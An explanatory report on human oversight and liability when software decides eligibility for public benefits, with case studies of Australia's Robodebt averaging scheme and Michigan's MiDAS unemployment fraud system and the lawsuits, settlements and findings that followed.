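# Human oversight and liability when AI helps decide who gets public services

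## How automated eligibility decisions work and who can be held responsible

Public bodies decide who receives benefits and services such as pensions, unemployment pay, food assistance and home care. These eligibility decisions can also cover how much a person gets, how soon, and whether they must pay it back. Agencies have long used computers for parts of this work. They now also use them to select applications for closer checking and, in some programmes, to decide cases without an official looking at them. Some of this software is artificial intelligence (AI), but much of it is ordinary code that applies fixed rules.

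Human oversight means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, correct or stop a system. Automated eligibility decisions raise the questions of what a person must be able to do for that oversight to protect anyone, and who is responsible when a decision is wrong. Some governments are only starting to settle these questions. New Zealand had no overarching law on automated decision-making by government when its justice minister asked for a review in April 2026, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026).

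### From application to appeal

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) reconstructs a real case from California's register of appeal decisions. San Diego County had stopped a person's benefits from CalFresh, the state's version of the federal food assistance programme. A new applicant living alone faces the same income test.

The agency first collects facts. The applicant reports income, household size and address on a form, and software may add records from employers or other agencies, which is called data matching. Mistakes can start at this stage. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian federal agencies, warns that a narrowly worded question can miss facts needed for the decision. It also urges agencies to agree early on what words such as "income" and "spouse" mean across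 linked databases.

Some agencies then use software to compare the application with earlier ones and give it a risk score, which estimates how likely it is to contain an error or fraud. A high score may lead the agency to send the file to an investigator or demand more documents rather than refuse the application, and the applicant waits for the money in the meantime.

The next step is to add up the household's income and compare it with the limit. In the San Diego case, the person had $728.11 in earnings and $1,950.30 in unemployment insurance, for a total of $2,678.41. The limit for a household of one was $2,082.00, and California's rules exclude any household above it. Software does such sums reliably, but the inputs may be wrong, and counting a payment in the wrong month could change the result.

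The decision turns that result into a legal act, such as a grant, a refusal or a demand for repayment. Software may issue it directly, or an official may sign it. The county must then send a notice that explains the legal basis. In this case the stated reason was that "gross income exceeds the gross income limit for a household of one". That sentence doesn't show which amounts the county added together, and Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla point out that the notice is often the only justification anyone outside the agency sees. The Commonwealth Ombudsman sets a higher standard. A statement of reasons should set out the findings of fact, the legal power behind the decision and the ways to challenge it, and a printout of the outcome is not enough.

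Whoever reviews an appeal needs a record of what the software did, what data it used and which version of the rules it applied, because the law may have changed since the decision. Without that record, the reviewer can redo the decision but cannot find out what went wrong with the first one.

### Fixed rules, learned models and the official's part

Fixed rules are instructions that people write in advance, such as "if gross income is above the limit, the household is ineligible." The NSW Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* (2021), a report on the Australian state of New South Wales, identifies translating law into code as a key risk. For example, the state's transport agency had programmed its system to send certain licence suspension notices only when the driver applied for a new licence. One driver, whose licence was about to expire, assumed that the suspension had begun and waited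 some months before applying. The six-month suspension started only when the driver applied. The agency had no power to backdate it, and the code could not be corrected until the next scheduled update.

Engineers build a learned model by giving an algorithm a set of past cases instead of writing explicit rules. The algorithm adjusts numerical weights by trial and error until its predictions match the known outcomes as closely as possible, and the finished model applies those weights to new people. A fraud model trained on old investigations may therefore give a high score to an applicant who resembles people investigators caught before, even if this applicant has committed no fraud. People still make the most important choices. They select the past cases, define what the model should predict, and decide whether to accept more false alarms or more missed fraud.

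Fixed rules are easier to inspect in principle, because someone could write them all out, but the NSW Ombudsman finds some rule-based systems so dense that nobody could follow them from end to end. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla likewise say benefits systems are hard to understand because of layered regulations and frequent policy changes, which burden applicants whether or not the agency uses machine learning.

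Whether a system uses rules or models is a separate question from what part an official plays in the outcome. In an automated decision, software produces the outcome without an official judging the individual case. In decision support, software scores, sorts or recommends, but an official formally decides. Not everyone uses the terms this way. The New Zealand Law Commission applies "automated decision-making" even to technology that only assists.

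How much of an eligibility decision an agency may automate depends partly on what the law asks it to decide. The NSW Ombudsman gives the hypothetical example of a payment that depends on age, place of residence and need. Software can check age and residence because they have right answers. It could also rank applicants by need, using their income, assets and dependants, but need calls for judgement, so the official must still weigh it personally. Under Australian federal law, software may make a decision under a statute only if legislation expressly allows it, according to the *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the country's federal laws.

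### Where the human stands

A simple way to identify a person's position is to ask what happens if they do nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares someone who must approve each case to a gate, because no decision goes out without them. Someone who monitors the system is more like a switch, because decisions go out unless that person steps in to stop or change them. For example, if a caseworker who must sign every refusal falls ill, the refusals pile up, whereas they still go out if the person who falls ill is a supervisor with two days to stop a batch.

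Another option is for a person to review decisions only after someone complains, but the reviewer sees only the cases that people bring, after the harm has happened. Revenue NSW, the state's debt collector, used software in ordering banks to hand over money from the accounts of people with unpaid fines. The people who complained to the NSW Ombudsman about the money did not know that software was involved, and some had nothing left for rent or groceries. Periodic audits can catch patterns that single complaints miss, but Baum and Laux note that an audit after the event changes how the system treats later cases without changing the original decision.

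The popular phrase "human in the loop" blurs these positions. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that it reassures the public without making clear what the person can see, when they can intervene or whether the intervention has any effect. A caseworker who clicks "approve" on every file is part of the process, but Baum and Laux deny that this makes the caseworker an overseer.

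*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight. First, the overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the result. In a benefits office, this usually means an override, an official's legal and technical power to replace the software's result with their own. Second, the overseer needs enough knowledge to recognise a bad result and know what would fix it. Third, they need self-control, which covers attention as well as freedom to act, so a job too dull for anyone to stay alert fails this condition. Fourth, they must want to prevent harm, which is harder when they also have a target for closing cases.

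These conditions can fail even where the official has an override and the training to use it. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Accepting the output is also less work than overruling it. Another reason is self-protection because, as the NSW Ombudsman observes, an official is unlikely to be blamed for accepting a wrong output but very likely to be blamed for wrongly overruling the software.

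Courts sometimes examine whether the official who signed a decision actually considered the case. In Australian immigration cases, the Federal Court compared when officials received the papers with when they decided. Some had not had enough time to read the file, and the court overturned their decisions because nobody had genuinely exercised the discretion. EU and UK data protection law has its own test of whether a human's involvement was meaningful.

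### Who answers, and in what way

Software cannot be held responsible for an eligibility decision, so responsibility has to fall on people and organisations, and several are usually involved in each decision. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law, starts from the premise that AI is not a legal person, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*.

The legislature sets the conditions for the benefit and may authorise the automation. The agency chooses and uses the software. An individual official may sign the decision, or a statute may name one. OPC's guidance requires laws that authorise automated decisions to nominate someone, typically a minister or the head of the agency, whom the law treats as having made them. That person will rarely have seen the case, but the nomination matters because some rights of challenge depend on there being a "decision". The Federal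 Court has suggested that a decision generally involves a mental process, which software does not have. Without a nominated person, an applicant might therefore have no legal decision to appeal.

The vendor that builds the system may make choices that the agency didn't know had to be made, such as how to balance false alarms against missed fraud. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer, such as a benefits agency, uses the system under its own authority. Buying software does not relieve an agency of responsibility. The Commonwealth Ombudsman holds agencies to the same principles whether they build a system or contract it out, and the NSW Ombudsman attributes whatever the system does to the agency.

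To answer for an error can mean quite different things:

| Form | Who usually answers | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Correction on appeal | The agency | A reviewer or tribunal replaces the decision |
| Judicial review | The agency | A court sets aside an unlawful decision, usually without compensation |
| Damages | The agency or the state, a vendor, sometimes an official | The injured person receives money |
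| Regulatory fine | The agency or a vendor | A penalty, which does not go to the injured person |
| Discipline | The individual official | A warning, demotion or dismissal |
| Political responsibility | Ministers and legislators | An inquiry, a resignation, a lost election or a new law |

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty for it. A claimant must often prove fault, for example that the agency was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement. State liability is a public authority's duty to pay damages for its own unlawful acts, and the conditions for it vary by country.

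The most accessible remedies tend to deal with one case at a time, which suits a caseworker's mistake better than a coding error that affects everyone with irregular earnings. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, government software miscalculated welfare debts on a large scale, but each successful appeal corrected only that person's debt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman therefore asks agencies to plan, before launching a system, how they would correct errors on a large scale, including by suspending decisions, remaking them or waiving debts. Public law developed to hold human officials to account, and the Law Commission of England and Wales considers judicial review poorly suited to automated decisions, according to SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*.

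An ombudsman can investigate a whole system but may lack the power to compel a change. The NSW Ombudsman formally suggested that Revenue NSW get expert legal advice on its software. Eleven months later the agency had not done so, and the Ombudsman commissioned the advice itself. The extreme case is what the Law Commission calls a liability gap in a 2025 discussion paper, where an AI system causes harm and no person is legally liable for it, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*.

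### Why oversight and liability are linked

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for oversight and argue that three of them (causal power, knowledge and self-control) are also the conditions of moral responsibility. A caseworker who cannot change a result, or has no way of knowing that it is wrong, is therefore a poor candidate for blame. Disciplining that caseworker makes them a scapegoat and leaves the fault in the system. The law need not follow moral responsibility this closely. A statute can make a minister answer for refusals the minister never saw, and strict liability does not require fault at all. Sterz and colleagues also caution against using their account as a legal definition.

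People without a real choice also seem to feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software gave each participant one, two, four or all six possible actions. Those with one option felt less responsible for a crash than the rest, while having two options or six made no significant difference. The single-option group also chose more accurately because the software had removed the wrong answers, which is why a designer might want to restrict an overseer. The study measured feelings, in people who were probably new to the task, so it is better evidence of how overseers may approach their work than of whom to blame.

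An agency pays for the staff time that careful review takes, while a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant and may even save the agency money. If the worst consequence is having to pay what it already owed to those who appeal, the agency has little financial reason to hire more reviewers or give them longer with each file. Green (2022) argues that policies requiring human oversight can make matters worse by creating a false sense of security and letting vendors and agencies shirk accountability for harm. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify its use, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit that justification to democratic review.

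Whether more liability improves oversight depends largely on who bears it. Sterz and colleagues point out that officials who must file a report on every override may leave a wrong result in place if they doubt they can explain the change. If the agency has the duty to compensate, caseworkers have no such reason to leave errors uncorrected, provided managers do not pass the pressure on to them.

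## Australia's Robodebt scheme and the debts it calculated wrongly

Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used software to look for people who had been overpaid benefits and to claim the money back. The scheme became known as Robodebt. The department ran Centrelink, which pays unemployment, student, disability and other benefits. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful claims at a total of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. The federal government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

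### How averaging created a debt

The software took the earnings that employers had reported to the tax office, typically an annual total, and spread them evenly over the fortnights. It then compared each average with the income the person had reported to Centrelink for that fortnight. If the average was higher, the software treated the difference as undeclared income.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, A$26,000 in total, and claims no benefits. The job then ends, and for the other 13 fortnights the person claims benefits and correctly reports no income. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the person appears to have left A$13,000 unreported while on benefits. If each dollar of earnings reduces the benefit by 50 cents (a simplified rule), the software calculates an overpayment of A$500 a fortnight,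 or A$6,500 in total, although the person owes nothing. The formula also understates the person's earnings in the first half of the year, but they received no benefit then, so this does not reduce the calculated debt.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits don't. Students are one example because the academic year does not match the tax year, as an expert for the later Royal Commission explained on Austaxpolicy.

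In an earlier judgment in the same case, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) described what happened after the software found a mismatch. The person received an automatic letter saying that the tax office had different information and asking them to confirm or update their income by a deadline. If they did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the software treated their original reports as wrong and used the averages. A second letter then demanded repayment. The scheme checked income from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, and people often struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years before.

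The Commonwealth could recover the debts by reducing later benefits, keeping tax refunds or taking money from bank accounts, and it also used private debt collectors. In 2017 Centrelink took A$11,500 without warning from the account of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

None of this was AI. The software divided, compared and sent letters, and anyone with the figures could have repeated the sum by hand.

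### The checks that officials used to make

By the mid-1990s, Australian benefits agencies were already using averaging and comparing the income people reported with data from other federal agencies. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report on six people involved in the scheme, describes how this worked before 2015. When the figures didn't match, experienced compliance officers investigated by asking employers for details and talking to the recipient. They averaged only when a full investigation had not produced the fortnightly figures. The commission found few signs that this had led to overestimates or complaints.

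In late 2014 the department could review about 30,000 of the highest-risk cases a year, but the tax data for 2013–14 alone had produced mismatches for 260,000 people. Officials counted another 866,857 uninvestigated matches from the three years before that. They proposed to calculate debts automatically from tax data, without asking employers, and one manager expected this to save nearly A$1 billion over four years.

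The new process removed the officer's inquiries and left recipients to disprove the debt. In Baum and Laux's terms, the recipient became the switch, because the debt went ahead unless that person stepped in. The recipient might not have understood the letter or even received it.

Staff had some warning of the effect in 2014, when they tried averaging on older records and the total debt rose by about 13%, although the people and their yearly earnings were the same. They also found that 94% of the 2010–11 cases they tested produced an overpayment. They could not tell from this test how many of those debts were real, because it did not establish what each person had earned in each fortnight.

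### Why the debts had no legal basis

Under Australia's Social Security Act, the amount of these benefits depended on the person's income in each fortnight. A yearly total cannot show fortnightly income without evidence that the person earned at a steady rate.

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, saw the problem early. In November 2014 one of its policy officials advised that averaging was inconsistent with the law and that the resulting debts could be wrong. The official could not see how the government would defend them in a tribunal or court, especially when Human Services had the power to ask employers for the real figures. Social Services' lawyers were more cautious, writing in December that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

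Human Services staff had read the Act differently. An internal paper from June 2014 cited a section that they believed allowed averaging. It treated the rule that averaging was a last resort as departmental policy, which the department could change. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging. It said that no legislation was necessary and that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Royal Commission later called the second statement false, in a passage Beach quotes.

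In 2021, the Federal Court declared that a debt decision was invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the Commonwealth had relied solely on averaged tax data to conclude that the person had earned more than they reported. Averaging could still be lawful where there was other evidence of steady earnings.

### Appeals that changed nothing for anyone else

Recipients could ask for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. According to Murphy, the tribunal had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt in about 29 decisions by 30 May 2017. These decisions did not bind the department in other cases, so it could accept each result and keep sending the same letters. It could also have appealed one of them to a court to get a ruling that applied to everyone. Murphy wrote that the Commonwealth could have spared many people hardship and distress by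 heeding the tribunal or, if it disagreed, by appealing.

One employee told the Royal Commission that the consensus among Human Services' lawyers in 2014 talks was that internal review and appeal dealt effectively with the risk of wrong debts. But an appeal helps only people who recognise the error and can contest it, and Murphy noted that many recipients were vulnerable and poorly equipped to do so. The 2014 policy advice from Social Services had warned that the government could not let averaged debts "reach a tribunal". The New Daily (2024) reported that Terry Carney, a tribunal member who ruled against the government on Robodebt five times, testified that he lost his post afterwards.

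The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the whole system in early 2017, after heavy public criticism. The acting Ombudsman found problems with usability and transparency that affected the quality of decisions, according to the office's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink’s automated debt system* (2017). But he concluded that the system complied with the law, and Human Services, which had paused it, restarted it. The Ombudsman did not know that a senior official had intentionally misled the investigation.

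The government ended the scheme only when it was challenged in court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. On 27 November 2019, in the test case *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government agreed to declarations that its demand for the debt was not valid, because its information could not establish that the applicant owed that amount. The orders were made by consent, so the judge did not have to decide a contested argument, and they concerned only one person. The government nevertheless stopped raising debts from averages alone, and in May 2020 it announced refunds.

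### What the 2021 settlement paid for

A class action began eight days before the *Amato* orders. Its main claim was unjust enrichment, meaning that the Commonwealth had received money it had no right to keep. The applicants also claimed negligence, for their financial losses and their distress. The Commonwealth admitted that averaging alone gave it no legal basis for a debt, but argued that it could keep money from people it had actually overpaid. It also denied that it owed recipients a duty of care.

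The two sides settled on the first day of the trial, in November 2020, and Murphy approved the settlement the following June. The Commonwealth paid A$112 million without admitting liability. It had already refunded A$707.9 million, so the settlement mainly compensated people for the time they had been without their money. After the applicants' legal costs, it came to roughly A$260 each for about 394,000 people. Another 202,000 received nothing, mostly because their debts had been calculated from payslips or bank statements rather than averages.

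Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but he considered the negligence claims weak and doubted that the duty of care existed. Even if those claims had succeeded, they would have added little to the money back with interest that victims could recover through the unjust enrichment claim, because they mostly concerned the same losses and damages for distress were uncertain.

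### Misfeasance and the problem of proving knowledge

Misfeasance in public office is a civil wrong that allows people to claim damages for an official's deliberate or reckless abuse of power. According to Beach, a claimant must prove that a public officer, acting in that role, did something beyond their legal power. The officer must have known that the act was unlawful or been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. They must also have intended harm, known that harm was likely or consciously disregarded the risk of it. Finally, the act must have caused the claimant's loss.

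Showing that an official should have known better is therefore not enough. In 2021 Murphy thought the applicants could prove that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. Murphy wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better guess than a conspiracy. The applicants had not yet claimed misfeasance, but they had sought extra damages by alleging that the Commonwealth knew it was breaking the law. The court rejected the first version of that allegation because it lacked detail, and Murphy considered even the second version weak.

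The history of the scheme shows why such knowledge is hard to prove. The policy advice from Social Services was blunt, but its lawyers wrote only "may not". Human Services staff thought the Act supported their position, and the Cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was necessary. An official who had seen only some of these papers could plausibly say they believed the scheme was lawful. Claimants needed the government's own documents to show who had read what.

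The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that sat from August 2022 to July 2023, made thousands of those documents public. Many had not been available to the applicants' lawyers in 2021. Two members of the class action then sought to overturn the first settlement so that they could claim misfeasance. They accused five senior officials, including the head of Human Services and its chief lawyer, of knowing that the scheme was unlawful or being recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties settled in 2025, before any court had tested those accusations, and Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026.

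Under this settlement the Commonwealth will pay up to A$548.5 million more:

| Part of the settlement | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Compensation, from which a litigation funder receives A$35 million | A$475 million |
| Running the payment scheme | A$60 million |
| Legal costs | A$13.5 million |

About 116,000 people have registered. Those who repaid more than they owed because of averaging can take A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Some others can receive A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. People with larger claims can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. People can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death of someone close to them and they became mentally ill as a result. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme stopped.

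Beach expected the outcome of a trial to depend on what individual officials knew. Misfeasance would have been difficult to prove, though less so for the period from 2017, when the problems were well known. Holding the Commonwealth vicariously liable, as an employer can be for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, would have been "smooth sailing" by comparison. Vicarious liability gives injured people a defendant who can pay, but here it also means that taxpayers fund the compensation.

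### Findings against individuals

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. In March 2026, the NACC reported that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Both findings concern deceiving other public officials, not knowingly raising unlawful debts. The NACC did not refer either person to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Their key admissions to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial.

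The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who was the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. But the Royal Commission had earlier found that Morrison knew the plan involved averaging and had been told that it needed new legislation, yet did not ask why the Cabinet proposal said it did not. The two conclusions are compatible, since a minister can fail in the duty to inform Cabinet properly without being corrupt.

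By June 2024, the Public Service Commissioner had found that four serving and three former public servants had breached their obligations, and seven more investigations were unfinished, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. The serving staff faced possible penalties ranging from a reprimand to demotion.

### The Royal Commission's advice on automation

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It said that where agencies automate decisions, people should have a clear way to seek review, departmental websites should explain in plain language how the automated process works, and agencies should make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing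 body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, covering the technology and its effects on fairness, bias and ease of use. The Australian Government accepted these proposals at least in principle, but it was still developing the framework in 2026, while Parliament considered bills on automation in aged care and disability support, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported.

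Publishing the rules would probably have made the most difference to Robodebt. A lawyer who saw that the software divided yearly income by 26 could have compared that rule with the Act without waiting for anyone to appeal. A plain explanation in the first letter might also have helped recipients spot the mistake. A right of review would have added less, because recipients already had one. This makes the commission's separate proposals on tribunal rulings relevant. The commission recommended that agencies bring significant rulings to the attention of senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions on social security.

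The commission also called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. But the commission's two recommendations on automation do not require an official to check a debt before the agency demands payment.

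## Michigan's unemployment fraud system and the lawsuits against the state, its officials and its vendors

From October 2013 to August 2015, software used by the Unemployment Insurance Agency in the US state of Michigan claimed back unemployment benefits and, unlike Robodebt, also decided that the recipients had committed fraud. The software was called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS.

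In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Carr (2024) traces the project to the 2008 recession, which left the agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion. State auditors had also found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and that it had collected no fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency asked bidders for software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". The software it got was a set of fixed rules, referred to in the court records as logic trees.

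### How silence became fraud

Judge Alice Batchelder gave the fullest account of the process in her partial dissent from *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. An investigation usually began when a former employer objected to a claim or when MiDAS found a mismatch between someone's benefits and their earnings. MiDAS looked for mismatches by averaging earnings, as Robodebt did, but over the 13 weeks of a quarter, so pay from a job that began in March could make benefits from January look improper.

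MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". The first question was whether the person had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored the answer "no". The second was why they believed they were entitled to benefits, and none of the eight possible answers was that they had met the conditions.

| Response to the second question | What MiDAS did |
|---|---|
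| "I needed the money" | Found fraud |
| Someone else had filed the claim or reported for the person | Found fraud |
| A mistake or misunderstanding about reporting | Demanded repayment, without a fraud finding |
| "Other" | Left the case for staff |
| No reply within ten days | Found fraud |

People could add a written explanation, but it had no effect unless they had also chosen "Other".

Most of the fraud findings resulted from people not replying to the agency, according to a later US Department of Labor investigation. MiDAS searched six years of past claims, so many of the people it contacted had long since found work. It mailed letters to whatever address was in the database, or sent a general email asking people to check an account they no longer used. Thousands of letters came back undelivered, and nobody at the agency followed up.

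A person found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits, plus a penalty of four times that amount and interest of 1% a month. At those rates, $400 in benefits became a debt of $3,232 after four years. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy group, called the penalty the highest in the country, when most states charged 10% to 15%. The agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while it used MiDAS.

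The finding became final after 30 days unless the person protested. The agency could then take tax refunds and part of the person's wages. Patti Jo Cahoo learned from her credit report that she owed $34,475 while she was preparing to file for bankruptcy.

Appeals offered less protection than the agency's notices suggested. State auditors found that the agency had failed to answer more than 90% of calls to the number on those notices. People who got a hearing did not know beforehand what evidence they had to rebut, because they had no access to MiDAS and there was no paper file.

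### What the 93% error rate measured

Most accounts of MiDAS report that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. The figure comes from a state review, published in December 2016, of cases decided by computer (Associated Press, 2017). Batchelder gives the sample as 22,427 automatic findings and describes the errors as cases that involved no fraud, which makes about 20,900 false findings. Some of the people wrongly accused may still have been overpaid, since someone who misreports their earnings by mistake must repay the excess but owes no penalty.

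The rate does not apply to every accusation from those years. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) applied it to more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, but the agency was still reviewing about 28,000 others. By May 2017 it had reversed about 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If that percentage held for all 28,000, the two reviews together would have found about 34,000 false accusations.

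The 93% figure is also less well supported than its wide use suggests. Cahoo and others who sued over MiDAS took it from news articles, because the state never gave them the report. Batchelder acknowledged that others had since questioned it. According to the state's evidence, MiDAS made 67,740 fraud findings. The plaintiffs argued that at least half were false, which would again be about 34,000. Even at the lower error rate of 47.5%, almost half of the accusations would be unfounded.

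### The right to notice and a hearing

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars states from taking a person's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare payments in New York. It held that officials must offer a hearing before stopping payments, because someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while they appeal. The recipient must receive timely notice of the reasons and have a chance to answer them in person before an impartial decision-maker.

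The amount of process the Constitution requires varies with the case. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. This flexibility later helped the Michigan officials because a flexible standard makes it harder to show that a new procedure clearly violated due process.

MiDAS had other legal problems. State law required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims and establish the facts. In September 2015 a Department of Labor official warned the agency that an automated system was not allowed to make fraud determinations, and in November the department formally found that the agency had violated federal law. By then the agency had switched off automatic fraud findings.

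The United Auto Workers union, a legal centre and several accused people brought the first federal lawsuit in April 2015, seeking changes to the system rather than damages. They settled in early 2017. The agreement made the August 2015 changes binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The Associated Press' *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017) quoted a lawyer for the plaintiffs who expected the agreement to ensure that people were told of accusations against them and could respond. A separate review under the settlement led the agency to reverse its finding against Cahoo.

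### Damages from the state

Sovereign immunity prevents people from suing a government without its consent. In federal court, it generally bars damages against a state, even for violating the US Constitution. Grant Bauserman and two other people accused of fraud therefore sued the agency in a state court, the Michigan Court of Claims, in 2015 under the due process clause of Michigan's constitution.

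The case took almost nine years, and the first long dispute was about filing deadlines. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that Bauserman and one other plaintiff had sued in time but that the third had not. The state then argued that its constitution gave the plaintiffs no right to damages.

The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument by four votes to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). It held that people can claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights unless the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. It also held that governmental immunity is no defence to these claims, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that a state which violates constitutional rights "is liable for the harm it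 causes", as the Associated Press' *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022) reported.

This was new law in Michigan, and it went against the federal trend. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) contrasts it with *Egbert v. Boule*, decided the same summer, in which the US Supreme Court made it almost impossible to claim damages directly under the federal constitution unless Congress has allowed it. For people harmed by software, a claim against the state also has the practical advantage of largely avoiding the question of what each official knew, which made misfeasance hard to prove in Australia.

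The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether the agency had violated anyone's rights. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, and the Court of Claims gave the settlement final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people shared the money.

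The dispute about deadlines explains why so few people qualified. The settlement covered only people from whom the agency had first taken money after a cut-off date, according to Michigan Public (2022), so those the agency had pursued earliest got nothing. The judge called the settlement "a 100 percent settlement or better" for the people the lawyers could represent under the limits the Supreme Court had set, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

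### Claims against officials

In 2017, Cahoo and others sued 19 agency employees and three companies in federal court under Section 1983, a federal civil rights statute that allows people to claim damages from anyone who violates their federal rights while exercising state authority. They hoped to represent everyone whom MiDAS had wrongly accused.

Qualified immunity protects individual officials from having to pay damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. A plaintiff usually has to point to an earlier case with similar facts, unless the violation was obvious. Officials are also liable only for their own conduct, so a plaintiff can't hold a director responsible just because the staff did something wrong.

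Accounts of *Cahoo* differ partly because the plaintiffs won important early rulings and then lost most of the case:

| Defendants | How the claims ended |
|---|---|
| The manager who led the MiDAS project | Dismissed, because the complaint did not describe what he had done |
| Three managers, mainly in collections and bankruptcy | Dismissed in March 2021, for lack of evidence that they had approved the policies or forms |
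| Director Sharon Moffett-Massey and policy head Stephen Geskey | Qualified immunity in June 2023 |
| SAS Institute | No longer a defendant by December 2020 |
| FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions | Settlement in January 2024 |

In 2019 the Sixth Circuit held that any reasonable official would have known the alleged conduct violated due process. At that stage the judges had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, including the claim that MiDAS had stopped people's benefits without notice or a hearing.

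The evidence differed among the plaintiffs who remained in the case. The trial judge, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, refused to let them represent everyone else because the claims depended on what notice each person had received. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2021), he also dismissed one plaintiff, Hyon Pak, who had answered an older, clearer questionnaire and whose case agency employees had decided.

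The other four were not receiving benefits when MiDAS accused them. The agency took their money months or years later, after sending notices that gave them 30 days to protest and explained how. The Sixth Circuit therefore held by two votes to one that *Goldberg* did not settle their case and that no other precedent clearly did, so both officials had immunity. The majority did not decide whether the procedure was constitutional, but it agreed that a computer program should not make fraud findings that depend on a person's intent.

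The judges disagreed about when the loss occurred. The majority thought it occurred when the agency took money or refused new benefits. Batchelder thought people had already lost something when MiDAS declared them guilty and imposed a penalty, so the notice and hearing had to come before that. Her view fits better with how MiDAS worked, because an appeal is of little use to someone who never saw the letter. But the majority disregarded the delivery problems partly because no evidence connected either official to them.

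The case shows how hard it can be to hold any one person responsible for a system when several people were involved. Moffett-Massey became director in April 2014, after MiDAS had started, and stopped the automatic findings after staff reported that it was finding fraud too often. Geskey had advised against the rules that produced the automatic findings. The District Court thought the project manager probably bore the greatest responsibility, but he was no longer in the case because the complaint had been poorly drafted.

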